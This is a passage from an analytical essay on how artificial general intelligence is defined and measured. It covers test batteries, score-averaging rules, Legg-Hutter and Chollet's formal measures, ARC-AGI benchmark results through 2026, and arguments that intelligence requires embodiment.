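The commentary's opening definition is harder to defend. Daniel Story, another of the philosophers on Daily Nous, points out that the commentary defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do but later dismisses the demand for bodily skills as bias in favour of humans. If human abilities set the standard, asking for one of them is hardly bias. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar shift, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because some definitions of AGI, such as OpenAI's, concern economically valuable work, and a system could be intelligent in a broad sense without meeting them.

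"Almost all" is also a strong claim to support with a selection of successes. A few tests can tell us a lot about a person because we know which abilities usually go together in people. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also find the kitchen and remember what you told them yesterday. We can't assume the same of a machine. For anyone who still favors tests, the obvious remedy is to test the abilities we normally take for granted.

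### Longer lists

Google DeepMind's 2023 grading scheme, *Levels of AGI*, was an early attempt to systematize this approach. It first surveys existing definitions of AGI. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, these include definitions based on passing the Turing test, being conscious, working like a brain, learning new tasks and doing valuable work. *Levels of AGI* judges systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it, and leaves out physical tasks.

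The scheme has five levels above "no AI". An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and may do better on some. In 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI".

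This removes the need for a single date for AGI's arrival, which seems right, since abilities come gradually. But "most cognitive tasks" is hard to check without a list of tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd credits a later paper with replacing this vague range with ten specific abilities.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and capable in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. Its more than thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known critics, who rarely agree about AI. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern IQ tests draw on. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different mental tests and analyzing which scores rise and fall together. It puts a general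 factor at the top, a small number of broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

The battery has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. Many of the questions are easy, such as what the main conflict was in a film the system watched last weekend, which direction the fridge is in when you face the kitchen window, or whether "tref" rhymes with "gref". The table gives the scores out of 10.

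| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. It also scored zero on several narrower abilities within domains where its total looked respectable. One was adaptation, which graders test with a card game in which the player works out the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Others were visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes, and avoiding made-up facts. A list of olympiad medals would not reveal these gaps.

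Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strengths can hide such gaps. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of its earlier work each time, and a model that makes up facts can search the web. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" that create a brittle illusion of generality. They have a point about memory, because rereading everything becomes slow and expensive when a job lasts for weeks. But they are too hard on web search, since people look things up too.

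The choice of theory is also open to question, because the statistical method behind it finds only abilities on which people differ. If every healthy adult did something equally well, such as recognising a chair seen from two angles as the same chair, their scores would not vary and the method would miss the ability. A battery of tests based on the theory could therefore leave out abilities that all healthy adults have but a machine might lack.

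The battery also has no fixed set of questions. It describes tasks, and graders use the best available tests to decide whether a system can do them. This makes it hard for a company to train on the questions, but two careful graders could reach different totals. A score of 100% represents mastery of every domain, which the paper distinguishes from merely having a degree, so many graduates would fall short. By Chen and colleagues' check, it is unreasonable to require such mastery of a machine, but reasonable to require that it remember yesterday's conversation.

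The scores are old for such a fast-moving field. In August 2026, the web page where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore not a reliable guide to current models, and the zero for memory especially needs retesting.

Wu Jiangfeng, a Chinese technology writer, reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When Will AGI Really Have Arrived?", 2026) that Google DeepMind now also divides general intelligence into ten cognitive dimensions to test. They include learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking. Mathematics is not one of the ten, though Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a whole domain. The two expert teams' lists are the same length but differ in content, so whether a system passes could depend on which list is used.

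### How the rule for combining scores decides the verdict

People who agree on the list of domains and on every score can still disagree about the result. Suppose one system scores 60 out of 100 in all ten domains, while another scores 100 in six and 0 in the other four. Both have an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 60. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 60 for the first system but 0 for the second, because any zero makes the product zero.

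| Rule | 60 in all ten | 100 in six, 0 in four |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 0 |
| Number of domains with full marks | 0 | 6 |

The two systems tie under the first rule, the even one wins under the next two, and the uneven one wins under the last. Researchers have seriously suggested counting passes. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and, as AGI Society reports, said that completing any eight would be strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail the other two completely and still succeed.

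Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that a system with a 90% total and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Their definition avoids this problem, since a system can average 100% only by scoring 100%, the maximum, in every domain. The choice of mean matters when people use the total to measure progress or decide that 90% is close enough.

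Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, reanalysed the scores on the principle that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, so that excellence in one cannot make up for a severe weakness in another. The method uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

AGI(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is a domain score and n is the number of domains. When the exponent p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0, is the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score for very large negative values. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one.

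GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24% under this measure, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (The 58% comes from an earlier version of the scores, which Fourati used.) GPT-5 gets 50% when p is 0.5, 16% under the geometric mean, and about zero when p is −0.5 or lower. Its zero for memory storage causes almost all of the drop. Fourati also imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%, compared with GPT-5's 16%.

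The geometric mean of any set of scores containing a zero is zero, so Fourati got the 16% only by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. With the current version of the scores, giving GPT-5 one point out of 100 for memory would raise its geometric mean from 0 to about 39. Human graders' measurements of memory aren't nearly precise enough for so much to depend on one point.

Fourati notes that the 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on another hard reasoning test. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are different quantities and the match could easily be a coincidence.

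A harder problem for strict averaging is that it gives the wrong answer about some people. A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, which would make their geometric mean zero, yet nobody doubts that deaf people have general intelligence. Severe memory loss is a less clear case. Henry Molaison, an American patient who could not form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on IQ tests. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with such memory disorders and doubts that these deficits rule out general intelligence. Molaison did need care for the rest of his life, so Fourati is right that one severe deficit can be disabling, but it doesn't follow that someone with such a deficit has almost no general intelligence.

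The choice of average matters much less for a system without any very low scores. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores on five benchmarks, which cover research mathematics, computer use, office automation, command-line work and professional tasks. The scores range from 41.4% to 97.6%, with an arithmetic mean of 66% and a geometric mean of 63%, though none of the benchmarks measures long-term memory.

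Dhar and colleagues point out another kind of unevenness that averages can hide. Two systems with the same mean score can be very different if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones. They propose plotting success against difficulty and calling a system more general when its successes are concentrated at the easier end and drop sharply after that. This is sensible, since a colleague who proves theorems but sometimes can't count is hard to rely on. But their formula penalises ability. A system that succeeds on everything up to a high difficulty has its successes spread over a wider range than one that handles only easy tasks, so it counts as less general. The measure is therefore fair only between systems of about equal ability.

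Requiring both a minimum score in every domain and a minimum average avoids the worst of these problems. Metaculus's stricter question already sets both requirements for its multiple-choice exam. For general intelligence, the minimum could be the level of an ordinary adult. A system could then pass if it were mediocre at music, but not if it forgot every conversation. Someone would still have to decide, since it can't be settled by averaging scores, which abilities a mind can lack altogether and still count as generally intelligent, as a deaf person lacks hearing.

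## The case that generality means learning new tasks efficiently

A test battery can show what a system does well today, but not how much preparation it needed. Developers usually have a good idea of what the tests will contain, so they can prepare the system for them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill this way, by writing their own knowledge into it or by providing unlimited training data.

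Suppose an engineer looks at a puzzle from an IQ test, works out the answer and writes a program that prints it. The program passes, but the only intelligence was the engineer's. Training data can have much the same effect. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by finding the most similar stored one and copying its move. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but it would fail if the rules changed.

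Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the team video game *Dota 2* after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

People have to learn *Dota 2* and chess, so playing well shows that a person can learn, but a machine's good play may only show that its developers prepared it for the game. A longer list of tests doesn't help much if developers can prepare for every item on it. Agüera y Arcas's point about untrained abilities only partly answers this, because training data that covers much of the web includes something close to most tasks a tester would think of. The obvious remedy is to use tasks created after training ended.

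### A score over every possible environment

Shane Legg tried to define intelligence without listing skills long before he proposed his test for minimal AGI. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter, another AI theorist, compared many psychologists' definitions and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this definition into a formula.

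An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that answers those actions with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a number of rounds and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter score an agent, π, by adding up how well it does in every environment, μ:

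Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets in the total. It halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means that the sum runs over every environment a computer could in principle simulate, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1.

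An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million, so doing well in the first counts roughly a thousand times as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated polynomial produces the same four numbers and then 58. Agents that choose the simple rule score higher under these weights.

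The measure tests learning because the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in and has to find out from what happens to it. Deep Blue would do brilliantly at chess and badly in nearly every other environment, so its score would be very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher. That is a reasonable ranking of their generality, even though Deep Blue is far better at chess.

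Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system. To confirm that a program is the shortest one describing an environment, one would have to know what every shorter program does, but some of those programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. There are also infinitely many environments to try. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value as computing time grows, but nobody can tell how close they are.

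Others object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. This objection is serious because very simple environments dominate the weighted total, and most of them are of no interest to anybody. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much better than some existing learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in processing human sensory input.

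The formula still helps answer whether a list of tests could ever be enough. Legg and Hutter compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. So they prefer to define intelligence in full and accept that any practical test only samples it. On this view, passing four tests, or forty, is evidence of general intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone built the system with those tests in mind.

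### Skill relative to preparation

Legg and Hutter's measure gives full credit for reward however the agent came by its ability. Chollet wanted to charge for the preparation. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, and his formula, leaving out the averaging over different courses of training, comes to this:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

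Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task, and value is how much we care about that. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the real task departs from the practice. It is close to 0 for a learner driver who has practised on the exact test route, and high for one who has practised in a village and takes the test in the middle of Paris.

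Suppose two systems learn a card game to the same standard, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. Neither knew anything about cards beforehand, and the difficulty is the same for both. The numerators in Chollet's formula are then equal, and the first system scores 1,000 times higher because it needed a thousandth of the experience. (Hours are a rough substitute here, since Chollet counts information instead of time.) But if the first system started with built-in knowledge worth 9,990 hours of practice, the denominator, which adds prior knowledge to experience, is 10,000 for both systems, and they score the same.

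Priors are therefore as important as practice, and they are much harder to measure. Chollet's formal definitions of these terms use the same shortest-program lengths as Υ, so nobody can calculate them either. He considers it impractical to quantify everything a system already knows, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. That makes it hard to compare language models with people, because the models start with far more knowledge than any person, although only the knowledge relevant to the task counts against them.

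Counting prior knowledge against a learner also has an odd result. A doctor who retrains as a vet in a year would score lower than someone with no medical knowledge who did so in the same time, from the same lessons. That makes sense for measuring learning ability, because the second person has done something more remarkable, but less sense for measuring general competence, where we normally want people to build on what they know. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's ideas, one speaker doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. This seems about right, and Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

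He does reject the idea of intelligence across every possible environment, and he compares the mind to the body. Human bodies can run, swim and climb Everest, far more than evolution prepared them for, yet they would fail almost anywhere else in the universe. He thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited way, so it makes sense to compare intelligence on tasks that people can learn.

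### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Chollet built a test on these principles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of grids made of coloured squares. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and the solver has to continue the line. The tasks need no language or schooling, only the sort of knowledge that psychologists think people have from very early on, such as that objects persist, that small numbers can be compared and that shapes can be symmetrical. Chollet kept part of the test secret so that developers could not prepare for it.

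People take about 30 seconds on a typical task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded in 2024 to run competitions on the tests. The tasks were much harder for machines. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. Making language models larger barely helped. The best competition entry of 2024 reached 55.5%, by the count in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5%, above the competition's 85% target, using a very large amount of computing.

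In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program at human level on his test could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and said it might prove entirely wrong. The models that reached that level turned out to be useful, especially for programming. But the Foundation argues that they reason well mainly in fields where they know a lot and developers can check answers automatically during training, whereas people can reason about things they know little about.

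ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. A task might include a small key that links the number of holes in a shape to a colour. The solver has to notice the key, count the holes in larger shapes and colour each one to match. People need about five minutes for a typical task. The Foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 people without special training and kept only those that people could solve. The winning competition entry in 2025 got 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The Foundation had already said that 2026 would be the test's last year in the competition.

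By then the Foundation had come to doubt that the puzzles were still new to the leading models. When it sent grids to Google's Gemini 3 as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code that ARC tasks use. This is good evidence that ARC tasks were in Gemini's training data, but much weaker evidence of how much that familiarity raised its score. A developer could go much further and have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on them. The model would then have practised extensively on puzzles like the private tasks, even if it had never seen the tasks themselves.

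### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games that give no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must discover what they do and how to win. In one game the player turns a container and dips it in paint to recreate a small picture in the corner, but first has to work out that the picture is the goal. The games advance only when the player makes a move, so quick reactions don't matter.

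Ten members of the public tried each game, typically for seven or eight minutes, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people as a group, but an ordinary person might not finish all of them.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs to complete a level the first time it sees it:

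Level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 moves and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Credit for beating the human figure is capped, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. This makes Chollet's idea measurable by using the number of moves as a proxy for experience.

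| System | Conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Official test, no added tools | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Official test, no added tools | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs, December 2026 | Winner of the offline competition | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | OpenAI's own memory features | 100% |

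The early scores were very low. Matching people on just the first level of every game, which is meant to be easy, would have scored several per cent. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find out what was going wrong. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 kept mistaking unfamiliar games for famous ones, including a key-matching game that it took for *Breakout*.

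It was strange that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the games, because it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. When OpenAI retained that reasoning and condensed long histories, the model finished all six levels of the paint game.

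GPT-6 Astra was a much bigger advance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. In a second run with those features, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes people who gave up. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected that machines might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. It now thinks leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

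By other measures, people are still more efficient. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The Foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished, and it estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. In 2019, Chollet mentioned computing, energy and risk as other things a definition could count. Whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person therefore depends on which resource is counted. Moves seem the fairest choice for a test of learning, because people aren't penalized for thinking hard before they act either.

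The competition results need more careful interpretation because entrants run a model offline for up to nine hours on limited hardware and can build software specially for these games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports 16.53% for a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% for another system built on the same model. The gap comes from what the engineers added, including better tools and further training. The Foundation keeps specialised systems off its official leaderboard because it doesn't want to measure how much human intelligence went into preparing for the test.

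### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

The Foundation called Astra's result a milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It gave two reasons: it had made clear when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI, and the games are much simpler than the world. Each game has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Real work involves chance, other people and goals that somebody has to choose.

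Both reasons are sound, though limited. The Foundation had stated the caveat before it saw Astra's score, and someone who picks up board games quickly might still be very bad at running a shop. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that Chollet's whole approach may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

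Critics can fairly ask what result would be enough to show that a system is generally intelligent. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No finite set of games could establish that a system meets this definition, although a single bad result could show that it doesn't. Turing took the opposite position, treating a pass as good evidence and a failure as weak evidence.

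In December 2024, when o3 had just beaten the first version, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Under this rule no single benchmark has to be decisive, because the evidence is that people keep trying to create such tasks and failing. The rule resembles the search at the end of Legg's test for minimal AGI, but it has no deadline, and a clever enough designer might always find one more odd task.

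The rule also ties ARC Prize to tasks that ordinary people find easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on the 2025 competition, describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". After Astra's result, the Foundation said it was exploring how to test for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself, and hardly anyone finds those easy. A version that requires them may well be a useful test of advanced AI. But failing it would no longer show that a system lacks something ordinary people have, which would make the charge of moving the goalposts much harder to answer.

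### Adaptation as the goal

Some researchers would keep the emphasis on learning but drop the word "general". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them, and firmly favor learning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of the four authors. They propose aiming for a system that can adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, because a list of skills to check would never end.

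They also deny that humans are general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history. Any decent chess program beats him easily, so they conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't see the countless tasks they would be hopeless at.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about the fraction, but most possible problems are of no use to anyone. Hassabis needs to show only that people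 can learn an unusually wide range of things. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that, so the remaining disagreement is largely about the word "general".

Their case for specialisation is weaker. They rely partly on a theorem that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every conceivable problem. Chollet had already pointed out that this average gives equal weight to all problems, including a vast number that would never come up in our universe. They also argue that a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. This is plausible for proteins. But a specialist might have been expected to win at the games in ARC-AGI-3. In September a general-purpose model did better at them than the specialised systems that came top of the competition in December, though those systems had to run on far less hardware.

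Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is also a very high standard, one that no person would meet. Anything that could learn to outdo people at every human task would be general by almost everyone's definition, whatever its inventors call it. The proposed metric also needs more detail. "Speed" could mean hours, examples or dollars, and Astra's results show that the choice can greatly change the answer. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks are useful enough to count.

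Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, also treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist" that would decide what was worth finding out, plan experiments and learn causes and effects from the results. The proposal's greatest strength is that nobody can supply the answers in advance, because nobody has them yet. ARC-AGI-3 scores reflect a small part of the same ability, since players have to guess the rules and test their guesses. But each game has a solution that its designer knows, while a scientist may spend years on a question that turns out to be a bad one.

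Most people would fail to qualify as generally intelligent if the threshold were Bennett's artificial scientist, just as they would if it were making revolutionary discoveries. Bennett's idea works better as a description of an advanced general system than as a minimum that every general system must meet.

### Keeping what it has learned

A system could learn every new task quickly and forget each one the next day. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning over a long period, retaining old skills and using them to learn new ones. Most human competence depends on it. A new nurse or bookkeeper is not much use in the first week, and becomes good at the job by remembering hundreds of small lessons about how their workplace operates.

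To keep his formula simple, Chollet assumes that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, although he says one could extend the definition to lifelong learning. ARC-AGI-3 also tests little long-term learning. Players must carry lessons from one level to the next, which ARC Prize calls continual learning, but a person usually finishes a game in less than ten minutes.

Models sometimes failed even over that span. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did, because the level happened to be forgiving. It made the same mistake on the second level and never recovered.

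Learning that carries over from one game to another is harder still to observe, because the designers gave the games little in common. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Keeping the games different is a good way to stop developers from preparing for the test. It also means that a player who has finished fifty games has little to reuse in the next one, apart from general habits such as trying each key to see what it does.

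The strongest systems of 2026 learned mostly by taking notes. In Frieder's system, each agent writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing, then consults these files when its earlier work no longer fits in the model's input. The model itself doesn't change as it plays the test games. Astra, with the standard harness, developed a shorthand for its notes. Its score jumped to 99.9% when it could also keep its private reasoning, which shows that memory matters a great deal even within a single game.

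An engineer who looks up last year's calculations is still drawing on experience, so it seems too strict to say, as some people would, that a system with a notebook hasn't really learned anything. But a system with months of notes would face the problem with rereading long records that Hendrycks and colleagues identified, and much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down. Developers could instead train the model further on its own experience, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones this way.

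The runs behind these scores lasted hours, so they can't show whether a system would keep improving over months. A better test would give one system a long series of related jobs, with no engineer retraining it along the way. Testers would check whether it learned the fiftieth job faster than the fifth, and whether it could still do the first one when asked without warning.

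## The case that general intelligence needs action in the physical world

Apart from the model car in Metaculus's stricter question, every test described so far takes place on a screen. Advocates of embodiment think this leaves out something essential, but disagree about what. Some think that moving around and handling things is a large part of intelligence. Others accept that a mind can think without moving, but doubt that one could develop without a body to learn through. Still others argue, without relying on a theory of the mind, that a system isn't general if it can't do the physical tasks people do. Because these arguments are different, rebutting one often doesn't rebut the others.

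### Elephants and chess

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the classic case for bodily skill in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He objected to programs that reasoned about descriptions typed in by people. In one standard exercise, a program used a description that covered only boxes, bananas and what was above what to work out how a monkey could reach the bananas. To decide whether the bananas were rotten, the program would have needed quite a different description, which a person would also have had to supply.

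Brooks's main argument comes from the history of life. By his dates, single-celled organisms appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Evolution took almost all of that time to develop creatures that could sense their surroundings, move about and stay alive. Brooks inferred that developing these abilities was the hard part, and that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once they are in place. He wrote that it is therefore unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it doesn't play chess.

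Brooks's laboratory built robots on this principle. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices taking empty drink cans from people's desks. It had no central plan. Its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so if a person handed it a can, it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

Herbert is good evidence that useful behaviour doesn't always need reasoning, but weak evidence that reasoning is easy to add afterwards. Brooks admitted that he could only hope his methods would extend to more sophisticated tasks. Language models have since learned mathematics and conversation without first learning physical skills, which is roughly the reverse of the order he recommended. If an elephant can be intelligent without playing chess, as in Brooks's example, then a system that plays chess can presumably be intelligent without being able to act in the physical world.

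In 1988 Hans Moravec, another roboticist, made a closely related observation, now called Moravec's paradox. Engineers could fairly easily make a computer match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but struggled to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and walking, and perhaps less than 100,000 to work on abstract thought. We see and walk so easily that we don't notice how complicated these skills are, whereas algebra feels hard because we are bad at it. Engineers should therefore expect the difficulty of reproducing a skill to be roughly proportional to how long it has been evolving.

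That rule has large exceptions. Recognising faces and voices is a very old ability, yet cheap phones now do both. The supply of training data may explain as much of the pattern as evolution does, since the web contains an enormous amount of writing and photographs but almost no record of what people's fingers feel while they tie a knot.

### Words and the things they stand for

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, proposed extending Turing's conversation test to everything people can do. To pass his Total Turing Test, a robot must deal with real objects and people in a way that nobody can distinguish from a person's. It can look like a robot, since Harnad agreed with Turing that appearance is irrelevant. But he thought that too many machines that work in the wrong way could pass a test of conversation alone. He compared this to inventing laws of motion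 for only some objects in some situations, which is easy to do, though most such laws would fail for other objects.

Harnad also argued that a machine would probably need a body even to pass the typed test. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently forever about objects it knew only from "hearsay". If you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, every definition would lead to more words you didn't know, so you would need to connect some word to something that isn't a word. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Harnad thought people solve it by seeing and handling things. He added that many species can move skilfully without having language, but none seems to have language without being able to move.

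Language models are the closest thing to a test of Harnad's prediction, and they have gone further by learning from text than he expected. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test as proof that patterns in text are enough to produce convincing language. This overstates the result, since Harnad meant a conversation without a time limit and GPT-4.5's judges had five minutes, but the result still counts against his prediction. Most of the text the models learned from was written by people with bodies, who had described a great deal of what objects do.

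An older paper, *Peeking Behind the Screen*, goes further than Harnad. It argues that only something with an essentially human body and a human life could pass a rigorous typed Turing test. But it concludes that the test is too hard to be useful, like testing people's strength with a 25-tonne rock. If so, a machine that fails after several hours might do so only because it never had a childhood.

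*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that general intelligence needs a body, partly because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have one. But those agents share other features too, such as eating and being made of cells, and we can't tell from these examples which features matter. Ma and Narayanan make a similar point about survival, which they describe as one very difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment. An agent in a digital environment could in principle have equally difficult goals. They think intelligence needs grounding, but that an agent can get it from any environment that has consistent rules and responds to its actions.

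Their example is a language model that has to earn a certain sum of money online by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs, learn what pays best and do more of that. This is a plausible picture of intelligence without a body, though a human helper transfers the money and gets the agent past websites that block bots. The conclusion also depends heavily on their definition of intelligence, which consists of motivation, prediction, understanding causes and learning from experience. The definition leaves out bodily skill, so it excludes Brooks's view from the start. They accept that a feel for physical things may require a body, and they expect AI to arise first in systems that have one, because a sufficiently rich simulated world is so hard to build.

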